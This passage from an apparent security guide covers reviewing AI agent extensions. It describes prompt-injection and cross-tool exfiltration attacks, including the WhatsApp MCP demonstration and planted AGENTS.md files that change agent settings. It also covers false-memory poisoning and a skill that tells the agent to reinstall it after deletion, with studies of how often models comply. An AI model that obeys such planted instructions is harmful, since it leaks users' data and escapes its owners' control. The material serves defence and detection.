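Stored copies work poorly for information that has to be current. A stored product list would have stopped money-radar's publisher from changing its recommendations, but the advice would have been of little use once the listed fees were out of date. The list would also have kept any bias it had when it was reviewed.

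### Allowing only named sites

Another option is to let the extension connect only to approved sites, if the agent software or network can enforce that limit. If Google's Stitch site had been the only one approved for brand-landingpage, the agent could not have opened AIR's page. The setup would have failed on its first use, and somebody might have investigated.

This works only if the reviewer compiles the list independently. Copying the addresses from the skill, the quickest method, would have approved AIR's page. Approving a large shared host can also let in a malicious page, because an attacker can open an account there.

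The list does not control what an approved site contains. If the organisation had approved money-radar's site, the publisher could have kept changing the recommendations. A strict list also breaks legitimate extensions whenever a company moves its documentation, and somebody has to handle each request for an exception. For 30 extensions, that may mean a few requests a month. A research assistant that reads the open web would lose most of its function if it were limited to approved sites.

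### Fetching the source again

A program can also fetch each page on a schedule and compare it with the reviewed version. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes a working example in Unbrowse, a system that turns websites' internal interfaces into skills. Every six hours, Unbrowse calls the interfaces that are safe to test and compares the responses with their documented structure. If a field is missing or a data type has changed, it marks the interface for another check.

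When checks run every six hours, a change goes unnoticed for three hours on average, compared with three and a half days when they run weekly. But Unbrowse is designed to find broken interfaces, so it compares structure. This kind of check would have raised no alarm if the publisher of money-radar had replaced all 60 products without adding or removing a field.

Comparing the full text would catch the new products, but it would also flag every corrected typo and updated date. Suppose, for illustration, that each exposed skill had one page and each page changed once a month. An organisation with 16 such skills would get about 16 alarms a month. ClawHub would get around 1,100 a day, and reviewing each day's alarms at ten minutes apiece would take about 185 hours.

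The program may also receive a different page from the one users get. Manifold Security found scam redirects that were cloaked, meaning they appeared only to some visitors, and observed them on Macs. A program running on a Linux server might not have received them. Fetching pages from the same kinds of machine that employees use therefore helps, though the page's owner may still be able to distinguish the program from an employee.

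For documentation, an organisation can combine this with a stored copy. The agent reads only the copy, a program fetches the original every day, and a person approves any changes before they enter the copy. A cloaked page then matters much less, because the agent never opens the live page. If somebody reviews each change within a day, the copy is at most about two days behind the version the program fetches. This is probably worth the effort for an organisation with a few dozen extensions, for any page with instructions for an agent to install or run something.

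## Checking extensions in combination

An organisation can review every extension, control its updates and store the outside pages it uses, and still install two extensions that leak data together. Each may have passed review only because it lacked a power that the other has. The agent has the powers of every extension installed in it, so someone also has to review the installed extensions together.

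### How data leaves through two tools

In cross-tool exfiltration, the model carries data from one extension to another. For example, a company might install one extension that reads contracts and another that posts messages to an outside service. After the agent reads a contract, the model can put the text into a message. Neither extension contains code for the theft, and the two don't need to be connected.

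The agent still needs an instruction to send the contract. The instruction could come from a malicious extension that directs the agent to misuse a trusted one, in which case a good enough review of the malicious extension would prevent the theft. It could also come from an outsider who puts it in an email or web page that the agent reads. In that case neither extension is malicious, so a search for malicious extensions finds nothing, and the company would lose a tool it uses by removing either one.

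The combination to check also includes the agent's built-in tools. Snyk found that its scanner would have missed an attack through the issue tracker Jira, because the attack relied on tools built into the code editor Cursor and the scanner covered only servers that users had added. An agent with a built-in file reader and command line may be able to leak data even with no extensions installed.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

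The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the malicious case in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025), using an agent connected to two MCP servers. One was a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a trivia tool with a harmless description, which the user approved.

At a later launch, the trivia server sent a different description containing instructions about WhatsApp. The next time the agent sent a message for the user, it used the attacker's number and attached the user's message history. The attack did not require the agent to call the trivia tool. The agent did ask the user to confirm the message, but the confirmation window showed a bare phone number and only the beginning of the text.

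Sandboxing the attacker's server would not have helped, because the server only supplied a description. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* explains that MCP keeps the connections to different servers separate, but the agent software shows all their descriptions to the same model, which can then relay instructions and data between the servers.

A list of each server's capabilities would not have exposed the attack either. The trivia tool had no dangerous capabilities, and the WhatsApp server by itself could already read and send private messages. Comparing the tool descriptions between launches would have revealed the change.

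Two days later, Invariant Labs added an experiment with no malicious server. The researchers sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the agent gave away the user's contacts. This attack took somewhat more work, perhaps because models are less likely to follow instructions in a tool's output than in its description. No extension had changed, so comparing old and new descriptions would not have detected the attack. Invariant Labs was selling a defence against such attacks and reported no real victims, but the published account is detailed enough to show that both methods worked.

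### What Android researchers learned from app pairs

Android runs each app in its own sandbox with its own permissions, but apps can send each other messages. *Towards Automated Android App Collusion Detection* (2016) describes how an app with permission to read sensitive data can pass it to an app without that permission. Testing for this is laborious because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of apps. *Collusive Data Leak and More* (Bosu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier analyses had covered at most several hundred apps.

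Bosu and colleagues used their tool, DIALDroid, to analyse 100,206 popular apps. Nextgov's *When Apps Secretly Team Up to Steal Your Data* (2017) reports that it found nearly 23,500 pairs of apps that leaked data, or about one in 214,000 of the 5 billion possible pairs. iHLS's *Mobile Phone Apps Security Breaches* says the analysis took 6,340 hours and cannot establish what the developers intended, so many of the leaks may be accidental. *Android Inter-App Communication Threats and Detection Techniques* (2016) points out that collusion is hard to detect because honest apps also exchange messages all the time. In *Identifying Mobile Inter-App Communication Risks*, Elish, Cai and colleagues (2020) calculated a risk level for each pair, so a reviewer could start with the riskiest.

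Researchers now compare agent skills in pairs too, but skills contain less evidence of how they connect than Android apps do. An Android app passes data through channels that appear in its code, so an analysis tool can search for them. An agent can pass almost any tool's output to another tool, often with no trace of the connection in either extension.

### SkillReact's count of risky pairs

For their SkillReact study, Wang and colleagues collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub and recorded which of eight powers each one had, such as reading files, sending data over the network or starting programs. They also defined ten forbidden combinations of powers. For example, they counted reading files and sending data as possible data theft. Of the 1,520 skills, 869 had a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 passed, which means only that none of them had one by itself.

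A set of *n* skills has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 651 skills have 211,575 pairs. The scanner flagged 47,075 of these pairs because their combined powers matched at least one pattern. Each pattern a pair matches counts as one hit, and the flagged pairs produced 78,878 hits.

A human auditor then checked 200 hits, 20 for each pattern, with help from two language models. Weighted by pattern frequency, 18.2% of the hits were plausible risks. The rest were mostly errors, such as a skill that mentions the network in its documentation but never uses it, or pairs with no realistic way to cause the harm.

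| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 22.25% | Pairs that the scanner flagged | 47,075 / 211,575 |
| 18.2% | Hits that the audit upheld | 200 audited hits, weighted |
| 4.05% | Pairs that pose a plausible risk | 22.25% × 18.2% |
| 6.78% | The most that the share of risky pairs could be, given 18.2% | 18.2% × 78,878 / 211,575 |

The 18.2% is a share of hits, whereas the other figures are shares of all pairs. To convert between them, Wang and colleagues had to assume that each pair's hits are either all real or all false. If instead every real hit belonged to a different pair, 6.78% of pairs would be risky. If each risky pair had three real hits, the share would be only about 2.3%. The 4% estimate for pairs is therefore a reasonable middle value, but it was not measured directly.

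The 18.2% figure is also rather fragile. Possible data theft accounts for 43% of all hits, and the auditor upheld two of the 20 hits examined for that pattern. Upholding two more would have raised the overall figure to about 22.5%. The only auditor saw both models' answers before deciding and never overruled them when they agreed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the result.

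At these rates, an organisation with 30 extensions similar to these 651 skills would have about 97 flagged pairs out of 435, of which perhaps 18 would be plausible risks. These pairs would need attention, but there would be far too many to forbid outright.

### How much depends on the model

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would use a risky combination. They installed flagged pairs and directly asked the model to download a script from an outside address and run it. In a version of the test with nine trials per model, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued commands for both steps every time. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded the script without running it in eight trials and refused in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused. Six models from other companies complied in between one and nine trials.

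The control is more informative. Wang and colleagues gave those six models the same request three times each and changed only the installed skills:

| Installed skills | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from a flagged pair | 12 of 18 |
| The other skill from that pair | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The flagged pair | 11 of 18 |

The models complied most often with no skills installed, so the direct request was enough and the combination of skills cannot explain their compliance. The control did not include Haiku, but a reviewer still should not cite Haiku's behaviour as evidence that two skills became dangerous together.

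However, the control does not show that combinations are harmless. In cross-tool exfiltration, the user asks for nothing harmful, and the danger comes from what one extension adds to the model's context. The six models also had no working tools in this test, so they could only answer in text.

In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested combinations in which one skill's output matters to the next. In their first experiment, one skill found a target, such as a file or device, and another could change it. Harm occurred in 33.6% of trials with both skills, 1.4% with only the second and none with only the first. Part of this gap comes from the experiment's design, because a trial counted as harmful only if the second skill acted on the target the first had found.

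Their second experiment is better evidence that combinations matter. Five models received 401 requests to install a harmful skill. On average, they installed it in 1.1% of cases without an endorsement and in 83.9% when a security-review skill had endorsed it first. Both conditions included an installation request, so the difference came from the security-review skill's output. A reviewer should treat an extension that endorses others as powerful, even if it can't open a file or reach the network. SkillReact's list of eight powers would not cover such an extension.

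The results also varied widely between models. With both skills installed in the first experiment, DeepSeek-V4 caused harm in 91.5% of trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. But Opus 4.5 installed the endorsed harmful skill all 401 times. An organisation therefore cannot choose a safe model from one such test, and it should repeat its own tests of risky combinations whenever it changes models.

### From possible to demonstrated risks

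Two extensions may pose a risk if their combined powers are dangerous. Demonstrating that risk requires showing that an agent will pass data or instructions from one to the other and do something the user did not authorise.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, built a system called KnotScryer to find combinations likely to pass that test. It links two skills only if four conditions hold:

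- The second skill can accept the kind of data that the first produces.
- The first skill's output reaches the agent.
- The agent can supply the second skill's input.
- The skills' files contain evidence for the previous two points.

KnotScryer then searches for chains of links that lead from private or untrusted data to a harmful action. Among 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean, it found 612 chains. Li and colleagues tested them in an isolated network with three agents and three models. They planted instructions in outside content that the first skill in each chain would read. On average, 79.2% of the chains worked within two attempts.

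They also tested a simpler method that matches skills by risk labels, much as SkillReact matches them by powers. With the model GLM-5.1, 16.5% of tests on a sample of the simpler method's candidates succeeded, compared with 85.6% for KnotScryer's chains. A reviewer with limited testing time would do far better with KnotScryer's list.

But that list probably leaves out most of the combinations that work. On a smaller set of 1,062 popular skills, KnotScryer found 13 chains, while label matching produced 829,462 candidates. Even on the agent where a sample of those candidates succeeded least often, 1.6% worked, which would be about 13,000 across the full set. Li and colleagues do not claim to find every dangerous chain, and a short list from KnotScryer does not show that other combinations are safe.

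It is also uncertain how many of the successful attacks needed both skills. Li and colleagues describe one control test. In the original attack, a phishing email led an agent with one skill for reading Outlook mail and another for sending email to send confidential contract figures to an attacker. When the researchers removed the sending skill, the agent refused. This is good evidence that this attack needed both skills, but some of the others might have worked through the agent's own tools.

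Ordinary scanning with Cisco's scanner had flagged at least one skill in 522 of the 612 chains. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the language-model version of that scanner flagged 37% of harmless skills in MalSkillBench. At that rate, about 60% of random harmless pairs would contain a flagged skill.

#### Two confirmed combinations

Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*, set a much stricter standard. They examined 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills, treating each one in turn as a new installation alongside all the others. Their scanner traces shared files, settings and calls between skills, and a language model suggests connections that appear only in the instructions. A second check accepts a combination only if quotations from the files support four points:

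1. The first skill really produces the data or instruction in question.
2. The next skill uses it to decide or do something.
3. The agent can pass it on without the user choosing that particular value.
4. The result goes beyond what the user authorised.

Three outside analysts reviewed what remained, and Gandhi and colleagues confirmed two combined vulnerabilities by attacking them in a sandbox. The first involved a skill that retrieves old agent conversations and another author's skill that posts to Slack. An old conversation contained a planted instruction, and retrieving it could make the agent post a message the user had not authorised. In the second, a skill that monitors news feeds brought in an attacker's web address, and a diagnostic skill sent a login token to that address.

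| Combination | GPT-5.2-Codex | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history and Slack | 2 of 12 attacks worked | 7 of 12 |
| Feed monitor and login diagnostic | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

None of the four skills was malicious, and the scanner had reported no problems when it checked each one individually. The agents could run shell commands without asking, so stricter settings might have stopped some of the attacks. Still, a model that usually resists is only a partial defence, because an attack that works one time in six has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts.

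Two confirmed combinations among nearly 1.26 million pairs is vastly fewer than SkillReact's 4% would suggest, but the studies counted different things:

| Study | What counts as a finding | Skills | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillReact, scanner | Combined powers match a forbidden pattern | 651 | 47,075 pairs |
| SkillReact, after the audit | A person finds the risk plausible | 651 | About 8,600 pairs, estimated |
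| KnotScryer | The files show a path that an agent could follow | 13,598 | 612 chains |
| *Scan Before You Install* | Analysts agree and an attack works | 1,587 | 2 combinations |

The two confirmed cases are a minimum, because nobody knows how many risky combinations of real skills Gandhi and colleagues' scanner missed. The scanner caught 99.6% of the risky combinations in a test set of 1,325 artificial ones, but its rules closely match the kinds of risk in that set, which came from Xie and colleagues' benchmark. Several research groups have also built attacks that spread a harmful task across several skills, and found that scanners that examine one skill at a time missed many of them. None of the studies in the table identifies a real victim of a risky combination, so the evidence is a better basis for taking precautions than for estimating actual harm.

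### Checking an installed set

#### Recording each extension's powers

The reviewer can start by writing a short record for each extension and built-in tool. Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) proposes labelling each tool by how trustworthy its content is, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out. An agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can send data out gives an attacker everything needed to steal that data. Given Xie and colleagues' results, the reviewer should also record whether an extension approves or endorses anything.

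Snyk's Agent Scan can list the skills and MCP servers on a machine and look for risky flows between them. It has to start each local MCP server to read its tool descriptions, so anyone with unreviewed servers should run the scan in a sandbox. It also sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk, which some organisations may not want.

#### Checking at each installation

Wang and colleagues propose an automatic check of the whole set of skills each time a new one is installed. The check takes less than a millisecond, and it warns about or blocks the new skill if it completes a forbidden pattern that the installed set does not already match.

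Used alone, this check soon stops being useful. It has only ten patterns, and each triggers a warning only the first time the set matches it. In SkillReact's collection, 70.5% of skills could send data and 45.6% could read files, so most sets would match the data-theft pattern after a few installations. If someone later added an extension that reads salary files, the check would not warn about data theft again.

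Wang and colleagues' second mode avoids this problem by listing every risky pair that the new skill would form. Adding a thirty-first extension creates 30 new pairs to check. At SkillReact's rate, this mode would flag about seven, which a person could review in just over an hour.

Some harm needs three extensions, such as one that reads web pages, one that reads customer records and one that sends messages. The number of triples is *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6, which grows much faster than the number of pairs:

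| Extensions | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 651 | 211,575 | 45,770,725 |
| 64,000 (roughly ClawHub) | About 2 billion | About 44 trillion |

At SkillDetonate's speed of 153 seconds per run, one machine would take about 18 hours to run each of the 435 pairs once and a week to run each of the 4,060 triples. A marketplace the size of ClawHub could not test all its combinations this way, and it does not know which extensions a given user will combine. It can help by publishing each extension's powers, but the organisation that installs the extensions has to check the combination.

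The record of powers makes triples easier to manage. Suppose that, of 30 extensions, ten only read outside content, eight only read private data, six only send data and six do none of these. Then 10 × 8 × 6 = 480 triples contain all three powers. Moving the six senders to another agent breaks up all 480, provided that the first agent's built-in tools can't send data either, so nobody has to examine the triples one by one.

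#### Testing the riskiest combinations

It makes sense to start with combinations where an outsider can write text the agent reads, the agent has access to valuable private data, and it can send or change things without asking. For example, company mail and an automatic message sender would come before a private calendar and a weather service.

The test can use decoy data and a harmless planted instruction in an isolated environment, as in the sandbox runs of single extensions. The tester should run it with the full combination, then with each extension removed in turn. If the decoy data still leaks with one extension removed, separating that extension from the others would not fix the problem.

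A tester needs 17 runs per combination to have a 95% chance of seeing an attack that works one time in six, which would take about 43 minutes at SkillDetonate's speed. Seven flagged pairs would take about five hours, plus the time for runs with an extension removed. A clean result applies only to the model and planted instructions the tester used.

#### Separating or restricting the rest

The organisation can split risky, untested combinations of extensions across separate agents, if those agents do not share files or memory. Dividing 30 extensions into three groups of ten reduces the pairs from 435 to 135 and the triples from 4,060 to 360. Dividing them by what they can do works better still, because it keeps private data away from the tools that can send it elsewhere.

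Separation also prevents useful work. Someone who wants an agent to summarise email and post the summary to Slack needs that agent to have access to both. The organisation can then require approval for the step that sends data. For the conversation-history case, Gandhi and colleagues' system checked eight other Slack skills and recommended one that sends messages through an MCP tool with its own permission setting. The user could then let the agent run ordinary commands without approval but require approval for each Slack message. Two of the other skills relied only on instructions telling the agent to ask first, which a planted instruction could override.

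An approval step works only if the user can see what they are approving. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the user had to confirm the message containing the stolen history, but most of its text was outside the visible part of the window. The agent software should show the full message and the recipient's name, and warn the user if the recipient is new.

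## Finding what persists across sessions and after removal

Uninstalling an extension deletes its files but usually doesn't undo the changes it made elsewhere. A skill that ran for one afternoon may have saved a line in the agent's memory, scheduled a job or registered a new server, and any of these can take effect weeks later without the skill. Moving the skill to a separate agent doesn't undo these changes either. Whoever removes a suspicious extension also has to search for changes that persist.

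### Where to look

| Place | What an extension could leave there | How an inspector finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's memory | A false fact or preference about the user | Export every entry and check when it appeared and what it came from |
| Instruction files | A standing order that the agent reads at start-up | Compare each file's fingerprint with that of an approved copy |
| Settings files | Looser permissions, or a different destination for the agent's requests | Compare the settings with approved ones, for each project and for the whole computer |
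| Start-up hooks | A command that runs whenever a session begins | List the hooks and trace each one to the program it starts |
| Registered MCP servers | A server that nobody approved | Match every entry to an approved extension |
| Scheduled jobs | A program that runs every hour or every day | List the jobs in the operating system and in the agent's own scheduler |
| Skills that the agent wrote or replaced | Instructions that no marketplace has seen | Compare the skills present with the record of what people installed |
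| Login keys and command-line start-up files | A way back in, or a command that runs without the agent | Compare both with a copy from before the installation |

The file names depend on the product. OpenAI's *codex manual* covers settings files, an instruction file called AGENTS.md, skills, MCP servers and automations, so its index is a reasonable checklist for Codex. According to hms-commander's *multi harness agent contract*, Claude Code reads a project's hooks (commands that agent software runs automatically at certain moments) from .claude/settings.json, and Codex reads them from .codex/hooks.json.

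All these places have ordinary uses. For example, *anywhere agents*, a shared configuration kit, installs a hook that refreshes the instruction file, skills and settings at the start of every Claude Code session. An attacker might want a similar hook, so the presence of one proves little. The inspector has to find out who installed it and where it gets its updates.

Comparing file fingerprints considerably reduces how much has to be read. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) describes a scan of 116 instruction and hook files in 43 code repositories. The scan stores each file's fingerprint and afterwards examines only new or changed files. It caught all ten fake malicious files that Workloft wrote as a test. On the company's real files, it flagged three, all Workloft's own security hooks. Workloft wrote both the scan and the test, and a scan that misses about a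 quarter of such files could still catch all ten.

The scan searches changed files for known warning signs, so it could miss a harmful instruction written in ordinary language. With only 116 files, a person could read every change. The stored fingerprints must also be taken before the suspicious extension is installed, since a scan set up afterwards would record the planted file as normal.

Fingerprints are much less useful for memory, which changes whenever the agent learns something. An inspector needs to know the source of each entry. If the agent doesn't record sources, the inspector has to guess which of several hundred preferences the user never expressed.

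### Leftovers in public cases

Some of the earliest malicious skills on ClawHub kept affecting users' machines after removal. Unit 42 describes skills that posed as automatic updaters, installed malware and registered a scheduled job, which kept the attacker's connection open after the user deleted the skill. ClawHub has since removed the skills from these early campaigns or marked them as malicious, but neither step affects a job on a user's machine. The attackers' main server was still working more than three months after researchers first exposed it, so any remaining jobs may well have still been able to connect to it.

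Zenity found a skill that directed the agent to add to its own system prompt an instruction to reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. If someone deleted only the skill, it might return in the next session. The inspector has to remove the instruction before the skill, or at least during the same cleanup. Removing the skill from its marketplace would help, because the agent could no longer fetch it there, but other repositories might still have copies.

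Another skill uninstalled Claude's built-in skill-creator, which writes new skills, and took its place without notifying the user. Zenity does not say what the replacement put into the skills it wrote. An inspector should still review every skill the agent created after the swap, since none of them went through a marketplace.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes an October 2026 case, outside any marketplace, in which the company's software stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing a known malicious npm package. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file that was disguised as ordinary engineering notes in the Downloads folder. The file directed Codex to change its own settings before installing the package. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, explains that these settings apply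 to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, would run the attacker's command. Deleting the file from Downloads would not have reversed the settings change.

Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security showed that a website can save such a file without a click, but not that one did so here. In its tests, Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts, though most attempts used a harmless program in place of the real package. For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file, designed to expose the user's login token through a settings change, and the agent complied about half the time.

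Forever Security also says that about half its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, though the company sells protection against this and its customers may not be typical. It argues that agent makers have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its folder's instruction file is working as designed. That seems too pessimistic, since Codex already follows these files only in trusted folders, and its maker could exclude Downloads from the folders that can be trusted. Until then, an inspector should include Downloads when searching for instruction files.

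### Storage and distance

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) offers a way to organise this search. It covers agents that run continuously and combine messaging, memory, skills, a scheduler and a command line under one user's authority. It defines a "sleeper channel" as an attack in which untrusted text enters through one of these routes, remains in storage, and causes harm later without further action by the attacker.

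One classification groups attacks by where the influence is stored when it takes effect and how far it acts from where it entered. The influence can act in a later session, through another channel (entering by group chat and leaving by email, for example), on another person, or on a program outside the agent.

| Stored in | Same session | Later session, same channel | Another channel | Another person | Another program |
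|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Earlier research | Impossible | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Long-term memory | Does not apply | Earlier research | Example | Not covered | Not covered |
| A skill the agent wrote | Does not apply | Not covered | Example | Not covered | Not covered |
| A file | Does not apply | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Example |
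| A scheduled job | Does not apply | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Example |

Fourteen of the 25 combinations are outside the paper's scope, and it does not estimate how common any of them are. An inspector can still use the classification's rows to decide where to search and its columns to decide which records might show the harm. If the operating system's scheduler runs a job at night, for example, the agent's conversation log may contain nothing about it.

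In an example from Maloyan and Namiot, an outsider emails the user a tip about a daily health check for the computer, including a web address. The agent saves a summary of the email in its memory. Days later, the user asks the agent to set up the health check from that email, and the agent creates a scheduled job that reports to the outsider's address. OpenClaw lets only the owner schedule jobs, but this rule doesn't stop the attack, because the owner did ask for the job. Security researchers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on somebody else's behalf.

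The attack leaves two traces, the note in memory and the job in the scheduler. If an inspector deletes only the job, the agent could recreate it from the note.

### Checking where an instruction came from

Before the agent carries out an action, the paper's proposed defence checks the origin of everything that may have influenced it. The defence labels each incoming item with its channel, its sender and the device it came from. Anything the agent derives from one or more items inherits all their labels, so a summary of an outsider's email keeps the outsider's label even if the model rewrites every word.

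Before a consequential action, a separate program called a gate collects the labels of everything the model has had in view since the session began. Consequential actions include sending a message, writing a lasting file, installing a skill and scheduling a job. If *L* is the set of collected labels and *T* is the set of sources that the owner trusts, the rule is:

allow the action if *L* ⊆ *T*, or if the owner has approved this exact action

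The approval covers a fingerprint of the action, including its destination, and expires after one use. It must come from a separate device through a channel the model cannot write to. In the health-check example, the note in memory still has the emailer's label, so the gate blocks the job unless the owner approves that particular web address.

The gate is outside the model because warnings inside the model's context are unreliable. Maloyan and Namiot gave one model OpenClaw's standard warning about outside content along with the poisoned note, and the model still created the attacker's job in 19 of 20 trials, and in 7 of 10 trials of a two-stage version. These are small tests of a single unnamed model, but they show that the warning alone can fail.

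The paper proves that, if seven assumptions hold, every consequential action the gate allows either comes only from trusted sources or has the owner's exact approval. The most demanding assumption is that every relevant read and write passes through one of ten checkpoints. A script inside a skill could bypass all of them, so the design also needs a sandbox around the skill. The theorem does not guarantee that an approved action is wise, and an owner can approve a bad address after a quick look.

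There is little evidence that the proposed defense works in practice. The reference software passes 42 tests, but 13 of these only confirm that the lines of OpenClaw code cited in the paper exist. A trial integration covers five of the ten checkpoints and uses stand-ins for parts of OpenClaw. It blocked the health-check attack and allowed a harmless job. Maloyan and Namiot have published a plan for measuring attack rates and the effect on 50 ordinary tasks, but the paper does not include these measurements. OpenClaw's maintainers had already declined a similar proposal because it lacked evidence.

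The main drawback is likely to be the number of approvals. The labels accumulate during a session, so after an agent reads one email from a stranger, every later consequential action in that session requires the owner's consent. If each of 200 employees had an agent that read outside mail in the morning and then took 20 such actions, they would have to give 4,000 approvals a day, or 20 each. Starting a new session for sensitive work would reduce the number, unless the agent recalls a memory labeled untrusted.

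An organisation would also have to decide how to label its extensions. If it trusts a skill's publisher, the gate lets through malicious instructions from that publisher. If it doesn't, nearly everything the agent does with the skill needs approval. The gate is therefore better at stopping outsiders who write to the agent than at stopping extensions the organisation has mistakenly trusted. Another layer in the paper's design partly addresses this by giving each skill a signed list of the kinds of action it may attempt.

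### How often false memories work

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured one kind of persistent state much more thoroughly. They planted text in documents that an assistant might read, such as news articles, legal filings and code, to make it save a false memory about the user. Such an attack works only if the assistant stores the memory, retrieves it in a later conversation and then acts on it.

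The first stage used 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. Of these, 500 were meant to change how the assistant talks or what it recommends, and 200 to change what an agent does with its tools. The later stages used 400 of the false memories in new conversations without the original document. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory.

The next table covers assistants that write to their own memory. The last column gives the share of related requests in which the agent acted on the false memory after retrieving it.

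| Model | Stored, conversation goals | Stored, action goals | Acted on, action goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom stored the memories meant to change its actions, but it acted on 60% of them when the researchers put them into its memory. A model that is good at refusing to store false memories may therefore still need protection from those added another way, such as by a script that edits the memory file. False memories were stored less often for every model when a separate program decided what to remember, though the rate still reached 86.4% for DeepSeek.

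The number of false memories an agent stores depends on the product as well as the model. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer when it received documents and memory tools the way Claude's or Gemini's products present them.

#### What the researchers tested end to end

The percentages in the table come from separate tests of each stage, so the last column is not the chance that an attack succeeds from start to finish. Pulipaka and colleagues combined the stages into end-to-end rates, using a separate model to select which memories to retrieve. For related requests, these rates ranged from 41.0% to 73.9% for conversation goals and from 3.0% to 66.0% for action goals, depending on the model. For unrelated requests, they were at most 1% for conversation goals and 5% for action goals.

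The researchers ran the later agent tasks in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw. On the assistants' public web versions, they tested only whether false memories would be stored. ChatGPT and Claude each stored 24 of 25, and Kimi stored 22. The researchers chose these attacks from ones that had already succeeded, so the results confirm that real products can store such memories but don't measure how often such attacks succeed in general.

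None of the experiments used a marketplace extension. But an extension can add text to the model's context much as a document can, so the results probably apply to extensions, at least roughly.

Unrelated requests rarely reveal a false memory, so false memories are hard to find by testing. Even if each ordinary task has a 5% chance of revealing the memory, an inspector needs 59 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Reading the memory entries is much quicker, even if there are several hundred.

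#### Prevention and detection

Pulipaka and colleagues tried four ways of telling the assistant not to save memories from outside documents. The most effective wording, which they produced by automatic optimisation, reduced storage to zero for Claude and Gemini and to 6.2% for Kimi on conversation goals. When they adapted the attack to this defence, Kimi's rate rose to 64.6% and DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to more than 20%. The assistants still saved what users directly asked them to save, so the instructions have little downside, but an organisation should test them on its own model.

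Detection looked more promising. One method examines a model's internal activity while the model reads a document. Given a random poisoned document and a random clean one, the method often had a better than 95% chance of rating the poisoned one as more suspicious, compared with 50% for guessing. As with extension scanners, most alarms could still be false if nearly all documents are clean. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have.

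The other method uses a language model to find and remove the planted text before the assistant reads the document. The best scanner scored above 0.96 at locating this text. Both methods check incoming documents, but after an incident an inspector has to search a memory that may already contain something false, which neither method does.

### Removing a malicious extension

Delisting the malicious skills from skills.sh did not protect people who had already installed them. TechRadar reported that these users still had to delete their copies by hand, and some may never have heard about the removal. After deleting a skill, a user still has to deal with any credentials it stole and anything else it left behind.

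The fake Claude Code extension that appeared in Cursor's store on 29 October 2026 is a fuller example. It was a code editor extension rather than a skill or MCP server, but cleaning up after it involved the same problems. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, it was available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users. It added the attacker's login key to the machine and installed background scripts that tried to open a connection about once a minute. On most machines the connection would have failed for lack of administrator rights, but the key and the scripts stayed. Cursor warned that uninstalling the extension might not be enough, because the scripts ran independently of it.

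Cursor's response and the earlier cases suggest this order:

1. The marketplace delists the extension, blocks further downloads and keeps a copy for investigators. Cursor also closed its whole extension store, checked the other extensions for tampering and replaced its own keys before reopening.
2. The marketplace warns everyone who installed the extension, directly if it can. The warning should give the affected versions and dates and explain how to check a machine. A notice on the extension's old page will reach few people, since they have no reason to go back there.
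3. Administrators disable installed copies, if the agent software allows this, and disconnect machines that show signs of an attack. They should save the logs first, because a clean-up can destroy evidence.
4. Inspectors search every place in the table at the start of this section. Cursor supplied clean-up scripts that report a failure if any of the known traces remain.
5. Users replace every password, key and login session that the extension could have reached, working from a different, trusted computer. Otherwise the attacker may capture the new credentials too.
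6. Investigators review the logs back to the first installation, looking for stolen data and for other systems that the attacker entered with it.

In the TanStack attack, revoking a stolen token could trigger the deletion of the user's files. Searching the machine before revoking any credentials avoids this, but a thief can use them in the meantime, so this order makes sense only if the search takes hours rather than days. If the credentials protect something more valuable than the files on one laptop, an organisation may reasonably revoke them immediately and accept the risk of losing the files.

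The log review has to start at the first installation because starting at the date of discovery is usually too late. In the skills.sh case, a review that began on the day Zenity found the skills would have missed the first three weeks of possible theft. If investigators can establish when the extension changed, they can concentrate on the period after that, but a skill that looked harmless in its first week may still have left something behind during that week.

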